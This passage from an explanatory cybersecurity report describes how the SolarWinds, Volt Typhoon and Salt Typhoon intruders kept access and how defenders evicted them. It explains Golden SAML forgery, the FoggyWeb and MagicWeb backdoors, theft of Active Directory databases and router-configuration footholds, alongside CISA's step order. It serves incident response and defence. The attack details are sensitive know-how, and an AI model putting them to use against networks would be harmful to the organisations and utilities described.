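A company can improve the estimate by giving the teams different methods. One could use the security software on laptops and servers, while the other uses network traffic, backups and the appliances themselves. Yoder and colleagues suggest scanning for live network addresses that are missing from the security software's reports, which can reveal machines that should have been retired years ago. They also recommend checking what each appliance connects to, since most have little reason to contact anyone except their manufacturer. Both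 teams still have to cover the whole network. If one searched only the servers and the other only the laptops, their lists would barely overlap, and the estimate would be far too high.

Defenders can also remove some footholds without finding them. Changing every password invalidates any that were stolen, and reinstalling a server deletes any malware on it, unless the malware sits beneath the operating system. CISA's instructions to the worst-affected SolarWinds victims relied on this approach. Any agency that could not confirm all of its account activity was harmless had to assume the intruder held the most powerful administrator's credentials on its Orion server, and plan the eviction accordingly.

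## Taking back the identity system: SolarWinds

When agencies switched off Orion in December 2020, they closed one of the intruders' ways in. By then, the intruders had copied the keys that some victims' servers used to confirm staff identities at login. With a victim's key, they could log in to its cloud email as any user, from any computer, without using Orion or the victim's network again.

### From Orion to the signing key

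The doctored update put malware on the server that ran Orion, which also stored administrator passwords. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, published in January 2021, reports that the intruders then went from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's, and used Windows' built-in tools to find out how the victim signed its logins. CISA was also investigating cases in which they might have got in without Orion, by guessing passwords or finding badly protected ones.

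The intruders were looking for the federation server. The pump maker has one too, running a Microsoft product called Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). AD FS checks a user against Active Directory and then issues a SAML token, a signed statement that the user has logged in. The server signs each token with a secret token-signing key. The provider holds a matching public certificate, which lets it check a signature but not create one.

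AD FS encrypts the signing key and stores it in a database. The value that decrypts it is kept in Active Directory, where by default only the AD FS service account and the most powerful administrators can read it. These protections don't stop an intruder who already has that level of administrator access. Mandiant's *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against APT29* describes how the SVR group, which Mandiant calls APT29, copied or queried the database and then fetched the decryption value. The intruders also needed the identifier that links each employee to a cloud account, which anyone with a working login can look up. They could therefore get everything they needed to impersonate every employee in a single visit to the network.

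The security company CyberArk described this technique in 2017 and called it Golden SAML. It doesn't exploit a flaw in SAML. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) explained that a cloud service that accepts outside logins is only as secure as the servers that authenticate them. On 7 December 2020, six days before the Orion disclosure, the NSA reported that attackers were forging logins after breaking into a VMware login product.

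Golden SAML attacks are rare. Microsoft blocks more than 7,000 password attacks every second, while its customer response teams reported only 20 Golden SAML attacks, on fewer than ten customers, over 24 months. But a Golden SAML attack can do more damage, because a stolen signing key can expose every account and a stolen password usually exposes only one.

### A normal login and a forged one

The table compares an engineer at the pump maker opening a mailbox with an intruder opening the same mailbox using the stolen key.

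| Stage | The engineer | The intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the login | Opens the webmail page, and the provider redirects the browser to the pump maker's federation server | Never contacts the federation server |
| Proving identity | Enters a password and approves a prompt on a phone | Proves nothing |
| Getting a token | The federation server writes a token naming the engineer, notes that the phone check succeeded, and signs it | Writes the same token, including the note about the phone, and signs it with the stolen key |
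| Passing the provider's checks | The signature, issuer, expiry time and user identifier are correct | The signature, issuer, expiry time and user identifier are correct |
| Leaving a record | The federation server and the provider both log the event | Only the provider logs it |

If the engineer changes passwords, the intruder still has access, because only the federation server checks passwords and the intruder doesn't use that server. The phone check fails for a similar reason. The provider relies on the note in the token instead of running the check itself, and the intruder can write that note as easily as the name.

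Removing Orion didn't help either, because the intruders had used it only to reach the key. They had copied the key to their own computers, as the think tank's intruders had done with the key from its mail server. The copy would keep working until the victim made the cloud provider stop accepting it.

Defenders can sometimes detect a forgery by comparing records. CISA advised agencies to look for cloud logins with no matching login on the federation server or in Active Directory. This works only if both sets of logs still exist, and the standard Microsoft licences kept cloud records for only 90 days. An agency that began looking on 13 December 2020 had cloud records going back only to mid-September, months after customers had started installing the doctored update. Buying a better licence extended how long new records were kept but did not restore the old ones.

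### Footholds that outlast the stolen key

SAML tokens expire quickly, and the victim might eventually replace the signing key, so the intruders used their forged logins to set up other kinds of access in the cloud.

The intruders' most useful targets were cloud applications. A program that archives a company's mail, for instance, logs in with its own credential and needs permission to read every mailbox. The intruders added a second credential that only they knew to such applications. They could then log in without anyone approving a prompt on a phone, and the application kept working normally for its owner. In some cases CISA saw them create a new application and use it to change an older one. They may then have deleted the new one to hide what they had done. To remove these credentials, an administrator has to list every application, establish who added each credential, and delete any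 that nobody can explain.

An intruder with enough rights can also add a federation trust, which makes the cloud service accept logins from a system the intruder runs. Replacing the victim's signing key would not stop these logins, because the intruder signs tokens with a different key. Administrators rarely add federation trusts, so a new one is easier to notice than an extra login. Mandiant also told victims to remove authentication devices that the intruders had enrolled, since an intruder can use an enrolled phone to approve their own logins.

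The intruders made some small changes, such as altering the permissions on mail folders so that any other user in the organisation could read them. They also switched off advanced logging on the accounts they targeted, and used the administrative rights that some victims had given to outside cloud suppliers.

Two later tools gave the intruders a foothold inside the federation server itself. Microsoft's *FoggyWeb* describes a backdoor that the group was using by April 2021, four months after the Orion disclosure. It ran as part of AD FS, with the same access to the signing key. When it received a web request to a particular address, which resembled the server's ordinary image addresses, it replied with the signing certificate and its key disguised as a picture. An intruder could therefore request the new key after defenders replaced the old one.

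MagicWeb let an intruder log in as other users without stealing the key. Microsoft (2022) found it while investigating an ongoing intrusion at a customer. The intruder, who had administrator rights, had made AD FS load an altered copy of one of its own files. When a login certificate contained a secret marker, the altered code approved the login and skipped the remaining checks, including any multifactor authentication. The server then issued a token for whichever user the intruder had named. Changing the key doesn't stop this, because the real server signs the token with its current key.

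According to Microsoft, the group probably installed MagicWeb during an ongoing compromise, possibly to keep its access while the victim was trying to evict it. The doctored file lacked Microsoft's signature, so a careful search could find it. But many organisations exclude the AD FS folders from security scans because scanning slows the server. The group also probably used a different marker for each victim, just as it had tailored GoldMax to each network. The surest remedy for both tools is to build a new federation server from clean software before creating a new key.

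### CISA's sequence, step by step

CISA wrote its May 2021 guidance for agencies where the intruders had gone further than the initial Orion malware. *ED 21-01*, CISA's emergency directive, as later amended, treated any computers that shared an account or a trust relationship with Orion as part of the same network, so a single shared password could bring a second office into the clean-up. Agencies had until 16 July 2021 to finish, or 90 days if they discovered the activity later, and had to justify any departure from the instructions.

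If an agency found forged logins or stolen administrator credentials, CISA told it to treat everything that relied on the identity system as compromised. Fixing individual servers and accounts would probably not remove the intruder, and a full rebuild was often the safest choice.

The guidance listed the steps in order but rarely explained the reasons for them, most of which follow from how the systems work.

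Before going offline, staff tighten the firewalls and make sure every computer they need to update is switched on. A laptop that stays off all week will miss the new settings and may bring back an old foothold when it reconnects. CISA suggested confining such machines to a small separate network until staff have checked them.

The agency then disconnects its network from the internet, which CISA estimates will last three to five days. During that time, an intruder who relies on the internet can't respond to each eviction step as it happens. CISA allowed an agency to disconnect only the compromised machines if it could reliably identify all of them, which is hard when the intruder is using stolen credentials.

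Disconnecting its network does not protect the agency's cloud email. An intruder with the signing key can go straight to the cloud provider, which can accept a token without contacting the agency's network. Until the cloud work is finished, staff should assume the intruder can still read their email and should plan the eviction over another channel.

The next step is to reset the password of krbtgt, the account that underpins Active Directory. When an employee logs in, Active Directory issues a ticket that the employee's computer can show to file servers and printers in place of a password. It protects these tickets with a key derived from krbtgt's password, so anyone who steals that key can forge a ticket for any user. To avoid locking people out during a change, Active Directory keeps both the current krbtgt password and the previous one, so a stolen key still works after one reset. A second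 reset invalidates it, but staff have to wait until the first has reached every server that holds a copy of the directory, which can take a long time on a large network.

While they wait, staff can delete the malware they already know about. Once the resets have finished, they reload clean software onto the routers and firewalls that Orion managed, because restarting network equipment earlier could interrupt the resets. They then unenrol any authentication device that nobody can account for and rebuild the computers that the intruder altered.

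After that, the agency takes back control of Active Directory and AD FS. It gives administrators dedicated workstations, separate accounts for separate tasks and a second proof of identity, and sets a different local administrator password on each computer. It does this before changing passwords en masse so that the intruder can't collect the new ones. With unique local passwords, an intruder who steals one can't use it to open every other computer.

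Staff can now change the credentials. CISA's list covers every Active Directory account, the accounts that programs use, local administrators, a recovery account that many organisations forget, and the keys that control network devices. It also covers the accounts of people who log in with smartcards, because Active Directory stores a password hash for them even though they never type a password, and an intruder can use that hash as proof of identity.

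Staff next separate the cloud from the agency's own network, create administrators whose accounts exist only in the cloud, and remove any federation trust they don't need. Then they revoke all existing tokens, because a phone or laptop that has logged in to cloud email keeps a refresh token, which obtains further access without another password. If staff revoked these tokens first, an intruder who still controlled an administrator's account could log in and get new ones.

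Computers in Active Directory have their own passwords, which normally change every 30 days. CISA shortened this interval to two or three days during the eviction. It also had staff clear the stored records that match website names to addresses and restart every machine, which removes programs that exist only in memory.

Finally, staff verify the work and keep any unfinished computer off the network. Senior leaders then decide whether to reconnect. Over the next 60 days or so, the agency moves its remaining administrators to dedicated workstations, makes their most powerful rights expire automatically, and takes the main Active Directory servers off the internet wherever possible. CISA expected this work to disrupt operations, and few agencies could have stayed offline for two months to complete it.

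Mandiant recommended removing the intruder's backdoors before resetting krbtgt, while CISA started the reset first. The difference matters less than it seems, because CISA's agencies were already offline and Mandiant didn't require a full disconnection.

### Why the signing key also needs two changes

If a company's old signing key stopped working as soon as it was replaced, staff couldn't log in to any service that hadn't yet received the new certificate. AD FS therefore allows a grace period, and Microsoft says the previous certificate still works after a single routine change. This helps when a certificate is about to expire, but it also lets an intruder who has the old key keep using it.

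Suppose the email provider accepts two certificates from the pump maker, a current one and a spare, and the intruder has stolen key A. After one change, the current key is B and the spare is A, so the provider still accepts the intruder's forgeries. After a second change, the current key is C and the spare is B, so the provider rejects anything signed with A. Mandiant calls changing the key twice a "double-tap". Staff then compare the certificates the provider lists with those on the server, confirm that the old one is gone, and revoke the refresh tokens.

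The pump maker may use the same federation server for its payroll and design software, and each of those services has to drop the old certificate too. *The 'Ghost' in the Database* (Mathew, 2026) describes a further complication that Mandiant found during an authorised test attack. Administrators had changed a signing certificate by hand, but the AD FS database still listed the old one. The server was signing with a new key that Windows kept elsewhere on the same machine. The testers signed their first forgery with the old key, and Microsoft's cloud rejected it. They then recovered the new key from the server, and the cloud accepted them as a top-level administrator.

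The administrators had retired the old key, but that did not protect against someone who still controlled the server. Mathew advises treating the signing key as stolen whenever an intruder has had full control of a federation server. After each change, staff should check that AD FS, the Windows certificate store and the connected services match.

### The right steps in the wrong order

Suppose the pump maker's intruder has also copied the signing key and left a backdoor like FoggyWeb on the federation server. The IT manager rightly plans to change the signing key twice, revoke all tokens, rebuild the federation server and reset every password. The manager starts with the key because it seems most urgent.

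At 9:00 on Monday the manager changes the key twice, and at 9:30 revokes all tokens. The staff log in again. At 10:00 the intruder tries a forged token, and the email provider rejects it. The intruder then sends a web request to the federation server, and the backdoor returns the new key. By 10:15 the intruder is reading mail again.

On Tuesday the manager rebuilds the federation server, which removes the backdoor, and restores the current signing key from a backup made on Monday afternoon so that staff can keep working. On Wednesday everyone gets a new password. The manager has now completed every task, and the certificate on the provider's list matches the one on the server, but the intruder has a copy of the restored key too.

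The same four tasks work in a different order. After disconnecting the network, the manager rebuilds the federation server, resets the passwords, changes the key twice and then revokes the tokens. The manager creates the new key only after the backdoor is gone and the intruder's copy of the manager's password has stopped working. By the time the manager revokes the tokens, the intruder has no valid key to get more with.

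If the network stayed connected and the manager kept the old password, the intruder could use that password to log in and reinstall the backdoor on the rebuilt server before the manager created the new key. Microsoft therefore tells victims to change the signing certificate only after they have regained control of their own network and blocked the intruder's route to it. CISA's original December 2020 directive likewise told agencies to reset Orion's passwords "after (and only after)" they had removed the intruders' accounts and known footholds.

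Disconnecting first also makes mistakes less harmful. If the pump maker had gone offline before Monday's key change, the intruder's request could not have reached the backdoor. The manager could then have rebuilt the server before reconnecting, and the new key would have stayed secret even though the steps were done in the wrong order. This is a good argument for accepting several days offline, because no team carries out dozens of steps perfectly, and an intruder who is still connected can exploit a mistake within minutes.

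Microsoft wrote that an organisation can regain control with high confidence even if its investigation is incomplete, but only with serious disruption to its business. In its experience, most organisations choose instead to fix only what the investigation has found. Whether this evicts the intruders depends on the scoping, which may have missed some of their access.

### Moving the key out of reach

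A hardware security module stores a key and signs with it but does not release it. If the pump maker had kept its signing key in one, the intruder could not have copied the key. An intruder who controls the federation server can still use the module to sign false tokens, and MagicWeb would still work because it makes the server issue them. But the intruder loses that ability when the company removes them from the server, so the module helps with eviction even where it fails to prevent the original abuse.

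The pump maker could also have the cloud provider run the phone check itself. An intruder with a forged token would then still have to get past a prompt on the engineer's phone. The company should also keep its cloud administrators' accounts separate from its own network, so that someone who takes over Active Directory doesn't automatically control the cloud. Neither measure removes a credential the intruder has already added to an application.

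Microsoft recommends going further and retiring the federation server. A company without one has no signing key of its own to lose, because its cloud provider holds the key instead. Microsoft has an interest in this advice, since it sells the replacement, a cloud identity system called Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory), but CISA also told agencies to avoid federation wherever possible. Moving to the cloud system can take years because many older programs still depend on Active Directory.

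In 2023, intruders whom Microsoft linked to China forged login tokens with one of Microsoft's own signing keys. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign logins for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its checks meant that business email also accepted tokens signed with it. ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* reports that the company had meant to retire the key in 2021, but it still worked two years later. When the State Department's mail was found to be affected, Microsoft at first assumed the intruders had used an ordinary method such as phishing. On 26 June it discovered that they were using forged tokens, and it then identified 21 more organisations and 503 affected accounts.

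None of the victims could have prevented this by protecting its own servers, and only Microsoft could replace the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the case, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the intruders had obtained it. A company that can't explain a theft has trouble showing that it has closed the route the intruders used, as T-Mobile's security chief said of other carriers.

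Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by September 2024 the company had since moved the signing keys for both Entra ID and consumer accounts into hardware-protected storage and begun replacing them automatically. It then moved the consumer signing service onto confidential virtual machines, which shield their memory from the computers that host them. Its November 2025 progress report says about 95% of the machines that sign Entra ID logins had moved to the same kind of protection. These changes address the weaknesses exposed in 2023, because a key that stays in hardware is much harder to copy and automatic replacement makes it less likely that a key from 2016 will still work seven years later.

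They would not have stopped an attack using a flaw that the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema disclosed in September 2025. Microsoft's cloud services used internal tokens, called actor tokens, when one service acted on a user's behalf in another. An old interface to Entra ID failed to check properly which customer such a token came from. Someone could therefore have obtained a token through a test account and used it to pose as an administrator of almost any other organisation on Entra ID. The attacker would not have needed a stolen key, because Microsoft's own systems issued the token, and obtaining it would have left no record in the victim's logs. Mollema reported the flaw privately in July. Microsoft fixed it within days and said it had found no evidence of abuse.

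If someone had used the flaw to create an administrator account or add a credential to an application, Microsoft's repair would not have removed either. Each customer would still have had to find them by checking its own lists of administrators and applications. New flaws may also turn up faster than before. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes attackers using the most capable AI models to find vulnerabilities and combine them into routes through a network. It warns that when defenders "close one path, attackers move to the next".

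## Removing an intruder who logs in with real passwords: Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon's operators steal employees' real passwords, so they rarely need to forge a login, as the SolarWinds intruders could for any employee. Once inside, they use the administrative tools already on the network, a practice called living off the land, and seldom install malware. A victim could therefore scan every computer it owns and find nothing malicious while the intruders are still on its network.

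### From one firewall to every password

In a February 2024 advisory, CISA and its partner agencies described how the group usually works, based on their investigations at victims. The operators first research the target's network, security measures and IT staff, then get in through a flaw in an edge device. At one victim, they probably used a known flaw in an unpatched firewall. The firewall also stored the credentials of an account with administrator rights over all of Active Directory, so the same device gave them both access to the network and control of it.

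With an administrator's credentials, the operators connect through the victim's VPN, the encrypted link that staff use to work from home. They open a remote session on a domain controller, a server that runs Active Directory. Windows locks the Active Directory database while the server is running, so they use a standard Windows feature to take a snapshot of the disk. They then copy the database and its decryption key from the snapshot.

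The database holds password hashes, and the agencies believe the operators work out the passwords on their own computers. There they can hash one guess after another until the result matches, with no login page to lock them out. At 100 billion guesses a second, they could try every eight-character password made from the 95 characters on a standard keyboard in about 18 hours, but 15 characters would take about 150 billion years. CISA recommends at least 15, though a long password is still weak if it is a predictable phrase. An intruder already on the network may not need to crack anything, because Windows accepts some hashes as proof of identity.

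After this the operators do very little except study the network and steal credentials again. At one victim they probably took the database from three domain controllers over four years. At another they took it twice in nine months. At a third, a security company saw them collecting credentials at regular intervals.

Stolen passwords stop working when staff change them, but the group's repeated thefts keep its supply current. Suppose the pump maker requires staff to change their passwords every 90 days, and an intruder copies its database in March. Most of those passwords will be useless by the end of June. But the intruder can log in and copy the database again if the password for just one administrator's account still works. Accounts that programs use are good candidates, because companies often leave those passwords unchanged for years.

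Repeated thefts would help explain the signs that the group kept access to some victims for at least five years. But a second theft from any one victim could mean either that the operators had never left or that they had broken in again.

### Hiding among ordinary logins

The agencies wrote that in some cases the operators "may have" avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours so as not to trigger alerts. On one domain controller, the operators saved a record of successful logins to a file, which could have shown them when each employee normally worked. They also cleared selected logs to hide what they had done.

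Even with complete logs, an intruder's few logins are hard to pick out. Suppose the pump maker's 60 employees each log in twice a day for 250 working days, or 30,000 times a year, and the intruder logs in four times. The company buys software that flags all of the intruder's logins and only 1% of the genuine ones. That produces 304 alerts a year, 300 of them false alarms, so the IT manager has to investigate an average of 76 alerts for each intruder login. In practice, the software may also miss an intruder who keeps office hours and connects from a nearby address.

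Theft of the database is easier to detect. Windows records when someone creates or opens a copy of it in an unusual folder, and these entries usually stay on a computer longer than those in the security log. Clearing the security log also creates an entry, which CISA says defenders should always investigate. Both events are rare in normal work, so even a small IT team can check each one. To stop an intruder from deleting the evidence, CISA recommends copying all logs to a central system that tightly restricts who can change them.

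The operators type many of their commands by hand and make mistakes. Microsoft saw them adjust and repeat some commands several times, and the agencies found a misspelt command in a victim's records. These traces can help investigators tell an intruder from an administrator, but only if the computer has kept a history of commands.

### What remains to clean up

If the intruder has left no malware, there is no file to delete. The company has to treat every account in the stolen database as compromised, even those the intruder hasn't used yet. It can reset all the passwords in a day, but this helps only if the intruder can't steal the new ones.

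The pump maker's IT manager could easily get this wrong. On Monday the manager resets every Active Directory password, then saves the new administrator password in the management platform so it can keep updating the laptops. The intruder's unused account on that platform is separate from Active Directory, so the reset doesn't affect it. On Tuesday the intruder logs in to the platform, reads the new administrator password and copies the Active Directory database again, which contains a hash of every new password.

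The agencies found that new passwords could also leak through an administrator's web browser. At one victim, the operators opened a file that probably held a network administrator's browsing history. About four months later they came back for the passwords saved in the same browser and the key that decrypts them. They have also targeted the personal email accounts of IT staff, which a company's password reset doesn't cover. CISA therefore advises organisations to stop browsers from saving passwords and to help IT staff secure their personal accounts.

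Because the group so often steals the database, the agencies tell any organisation that detects it to assume that the intruder controls all of Active Directory. They recommend eight steps:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet or, if that is impossible, block all non-essential traffic.
2. Reset the passwords of users, administrators and built-in accounts, including the double reset of krbtgt.
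3. Check the settings on firewalls and other network devices, including the ones they load when they restart. If an intruder has changed any, replace the passwords and keys that control the devices and update their software.
4. Report the intrusion to one of the agencies.
5. Give cloud administrators accounts that exist only in the cloud, remove privileges they don't need, and check any recently added applications.
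6. Reconnect when senior leaders have enough confidence in the work.
7. Restrict remote-access tools.
8. Consider sharing technical details with the agencies or the industry's own information-sharing group.

The password reset comes before the firewall check. This order is safe if the network is offline, but an organisation that has to stay connected would do better to secure its firewall first, since an intruder who controls the firewall might get back in and collect the new passwords.

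The agencies also say that defenders who want to avoid alerting the intruder, for instance while gathering intelligence, can reduce the privileges of the affected accounts without closing them. This only contains the intruder, who can still log in.

### Why small utilities struggle

Some of the group's victims are small organisations that supply larger ones or serve important locations. Many have few or no IT staff and depend on an outside company to run their network. Lauren Zabierek of the Institute for Security and Technology said in Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities* that we can't expect a water utility to defend itself against a foreign state.

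The control systems that run pumps, valves and switches make eviction harder because some keep no logs, or keep them in formats that ordinary security software can't read. CISA suggests recording their network traffic instead, but a utility that starts recording after it discovers the intruder will have no traffic records from the preceding months.

Manufacturers often ship every unit of a product with the same password, and Volt Typhoon's operators have tried these default passwords on victims' control equipment. If a pump controller has its own password, changing everyone's Active Directory password leaves it the same. Some equipment has a password that can't be changed, so CISA advises utilities to put those devices on a separate part of the network and watch them closely.

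A utility also can't switch everything off for the clean-up. A government office can manage for several days without email, but a water plant has to keep treating water. If its operators adjust the chemical dosing through the office network, disconnecting that network could interrupt treatment. CISA tells utilities to find out in advance which processes depend on which computers, and to practise running the essential processes by hand.

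At one water utility, the intruders spent nine months moving between servers and reached one next to the control systems. It held a list of saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The agencies concluded that the group may have been able to use these connections, but they did not report that it had done so. Either way, the utility would have to check and secure each of those sites, and some may be unstaffed buildings miles apart.

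### Littleton, Massachusetts

The best-documented victim is the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which serves two small towns north-west of Boston. According to the American Public Power Association, general manager Nick Lawler got a call on a Friday in November 2023 from someone who said he was from the FBI. The caller said the utility was one of about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon and asked Lawler to click on a link in his personal email. Lawler suspected a scam and rang the local FBI office, but he still had doubts until agents from the FBI and CISA arrived on Monday.

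The utility was already installing network sensors from Dragos, an industrial-security company, under a federally funded programme. It sped up the installation, and Dragos' analysts saw the intruders using file sharing and remote desktop sessions to move between computers close to the control systems. Lawler said the threat became real to him when he saw the activity logs.

The intruders had got in through a flaw in a firewall and then posed as employees. Lawler told Boston 25 News that the flaw was a zero-day, meaning no patch was available when attackers first used it. But the American Public Power Association reports that a patch existed and that the outside company managing the utility's security had not finished installing it. MITRE's summary of a *Dark Reading* article describes the flaw as a year old. If a patch was available, installing it promptly might have kept the intruders out.

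The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* says the intrusion began in February 2023. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* gives the most widely repeated length, 300 days, and MITRE says it was over 300. Even if the intruders arrived on 1 February, only 289 days had passed by the FBI's call, so both figures must include time after the call.

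That is plausible, because the government chose to wait. With Lawler's permission, federal investigators watched the intruders for about another month to learn their methods. The utility's network remained exposed throughout, and much of the benefit went to other victims and the government.

Dragos found that the intruders had taken data but no sensitive customer information. They were looking for operating procedures and data on the layout of the electricity grid, which would help someone choose what to attack. CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing* reports that the investigators caught them before they could control the water system.

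It is less clear what stopped them. According to MITRE, the control systems were protected because the utility had separated them from the rest of its network. But the American Public Power Association describes a network on which anyone with an administrator's credentials could reach everything, and Dragos lists mixed office and control traffic among the utility's problems. The control systems may have been partly separated, or the intruders may not have tried to go further.

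The utility then rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help, isolating the most important parts from each other. Boston 25 News puts the cost at more than $50,000. This probably understates the value of the work, since the federal experts helped for free and a utility of this size would otherwise have had to hire people with the same skills.

CISA later scanned the new network for weaknesses and ran a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. A year after the discovery, Lawler said the attack had caused no harm to the utility or its customers. The penetration test can't show that the earlier intruders have gone. The rebuild is better evidence, because it would have removed most footholds whether or not anyone had found them. But Dragos said it couldn't share much about the case while law enforcement operations continued, so outsiders can't check how thorough the work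 was.

### Victims that nobody has found

Littleton learned of its intruders from the FBI about nine months after they got in. Other utilities may also have intruders but have had no warning from the FBI.

Counts of known victims have continued to rise. The telecommunications company Lumen, whose researchers uncovered the group's rotating set of hijacked devices, has notified hundreds of victims, including water and energy companies, according to Kapko. Lumen's lead researcher warned against treating this as "a complete census". *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Energy Department facilities were also affected. Adding Lumen's victims to the 200 from 2023 could count some organisations twice. US officials have said that any total is probably too low.

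Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, went further in February 2026, saying in The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* that there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". He thought several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove the group but many water utilities never would, so part of US infrastructure would stay compromised if nothing changes.

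Lee's company, Dragos, has investigated several of these intrusions, which makes his opinion more credible, but he inferred it from what small utilities can do and gave no count. Dragos also sells the monitoring that such utilities lack. Littleton's case partly supports him, since outsiders found the intruders there. Tim Haugh, who led the NSA until April 2025, was more cautious. He told CBS News that it was unclear how far China had got into American systems. He also said that removing an intruder takes much more effort than keeping one out.

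Investigators have direct evidence that the activity continues. While responding to incidents at American electricity and water utilities, Dragos (2026) saw a second group, which it calls Sylvanite, steal Active Directory credentials. Dragos says Sylvanite passes its access to Voltzite, the firm's name for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon. After a utility evicts one group, the other may therefore still have its passwords.

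The group's purpose is also an inference, though the evidence for it has grown. In May 2023, according to Bamber and Shelley, Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. Nine months later, the US agencies had high confidence in a broader version of this assessment, largely because the intruders were so inactive. Dragos has since seen Voltzite copy settings and alarm data from engineers' computers and investigate what would make an industrial process shut down. This is stronger evidence than inactivity because an ordinary spy would have little use for that information.

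## Cleaning routers and telephone networks: Salt Typhoon

Resetting passwords is a large part of evicting an intruder like Volt Typhoon, but it does not change a router's settings, which Salt Typhoon's operators often used to keep their access. A router passes data from one network to the next. Its configuration is a text file that sets who may log in, which connections to accept and where to send traffic. The intruders needed little malware because routers already have functions for remote login, copying traffic and running small programs.

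### Footholds in the settings

The August 2025 advisory by the NSA and its partner agencies describes the changes the intruders made. In the simplest, they added their own address to the router's access list, the part of the configuration that names the addresses allowed to connect. They often used a list with an unremarkable number, such as 20. The router then accepted their connections as it would those of the carrier's engineers.

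They also created administrator accounts and added their own keys to the router's SSH service, the standard encrypted way to log in to a device remotely. A key works without a password, so changing the router's passwords doesn't cancel it. On some routers they switched on extra login services and gave them unusual port numbers. A port number identifies which service on a device a connection is for. Monitoring tools that watch only the standard ports would miss these logins.

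The intruders used tunnels, which wrap one stream of data inside another, to hide their traffic. The agencies think they chose types of tunnel that would look normal on each network. Someone who connects through a tunnel can appear in the router's logs under a local address. In at least one case, the intruders used tunnels to move data back to China.

Some Cisco routers can also run a Linux container, a small, separate computing environment meant for engineers' own scripts. The router's ordinary logs don't cover activity inside it. The intruders used containers to store tools and process captured data, and could delete the containers afterwards. On another family of Cisco routers, the router software runs on top of Linux. There the intruders switched on a Linux login service that is off by default and gave a new account full control of the underlying system. An engineer could read the router's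 whole configuration without seeing that account, because it belongs to Linux and not to the router software.

Each of these changes has an innocent use, so finding one doesn't prove an intrusion.

| Change | Innocent use | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| New address in an access list | Admitting engineers from a new office | Match it to an approved request |
| New account or key | A new employee | Match it to a named member of staff |
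| Login service on an unusual port | An old workaround | Scan the router from outside and list every port that answers |
| Tunnel | Linking two sites | Find out who owns the other end |
| Copying of traffic | Tracing a fault | Send an alert whenever anyone starts a copy |
| Linux container | Running maintenance scripts | List all containers and collect their own logs |

### How one router opens the next

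Large carriers usually manage logins centrally. When an engineer connects to a router, the router sends the password to a login server, often using a protocol called TACACS+, and the server accepts or rejects the login. The router and the server encrypt these messages with a shared secret.

In a case the agencies describe, the intruders used a Cisco router's built-in recording function to capture this login traffic, then copied the recording out. In at least one case the router's configuration also contained the shared secret, in an old, easily reversed encoding. Anyone with both could decrypt the recording on their own computer and read the administrators' passwords. Defenders stopped the intruders in the described case before they went further. The intruders have also replaced the login server's address in a router's settings with the address of a machine they control, so that the router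 sends them the next engineer's login attempt.

An administrator's password may work on every router that uses the same server. In a letter about telecommunications security, Senators Wyden and Warner wrote that carriers had reused credentials across network equipment and let top administrators log in without a second proof of identity.

The intruders had other ways to reach many routers at once. Some carriers run a program that logs in to each router to back up its configuration, and the intruders used that program's credentials. They also abused SNMP, a protocol for monitoring network devices. Older versions protect a device with little more than a shared password, which was still "public" or "private" on many of the compromised devices. If a neighbouring router allowed changes over SNMP, the intruders could reconfigure it without logging in.

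Carriers also connect directly to each other and to their business customers, and the intruders used these links to move between companies. The attempt on T-Mobile came through another provider's network. According to the agencies, the intruders may break into a device regardless of who owns it, because a company that doesn't interest them can still provide a path to one that does. The pump maker could be such a company. If the intruders took over the router that links it to its carrier, they could try to get from there into either company's network. If the carrier manages that router, the pump maker might not have a password for it.

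A carrier can clean only its own equipment. If a network it connects to is still compromised, the carrier has to restrict traffic between the two networks and, in particular, block logins to its routers from the compromised one.

### Known flaws were enough

By August 2025 these intruders were having "considerable success" with flaws that manufacturers had already disclosed, and the agencies had not seen them use a zero-day. The agencies listed five flaws that defenders should fix first, in equipment from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. One of the Cisco flaws let an outsider create an administrator account on a router without logging in.

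The oldest of the five dates from 2018 and affects Smart Install, a Cisco feature for setting up new equipment remotely. Route Fifty's *Salt Typhoon hackers exploited stolen credentials and a 7-year-old software flaw* (2025) reported that Cisco found in its own investigation that the group had used stolen logins and a seven-year-old flaw in Cisco products. Two months earlier, a senior CISA official had said that none of the group's methods appeared new or highly sophisticated, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks*.

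The absence of known zero-days is only weak evidence that the intruders used none, because investigators never found the entry point in some cases. The agencies called the intruders' ways in "a critical information gap". According to CyberScoop, Kristi Noem, as homeland security secretary, told a House committee that CISA had told her it didn't know how the intrusion happened. In the known cases, though, prompt patching would have closed many of the routes these intruders used.

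Patching has been slow. CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows* reports that the security company Censys counted more than 200,000 internet-facing devices of four types that the group is known or thought to have targeted. The number had fallen by only 25% in the six months after October 2024. Not all of these devices were vulnerable, and most of their owners were probably never victims, but any vulnerable device is a possible way in.

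### How many companies, and for how long

In December 2024 US officials said at least nine American telecommunications companies had been compromised. Axios cited a Politico report that up to 80 telephone and internet providers had probably been affected, and Route Fifty reported that several hundred organisations had been warned they might be at risk. These figures range from confirmed break-ins to possible exposure, so they don't necessarily conflict. At the time, officials said they still didn't know the full scope.

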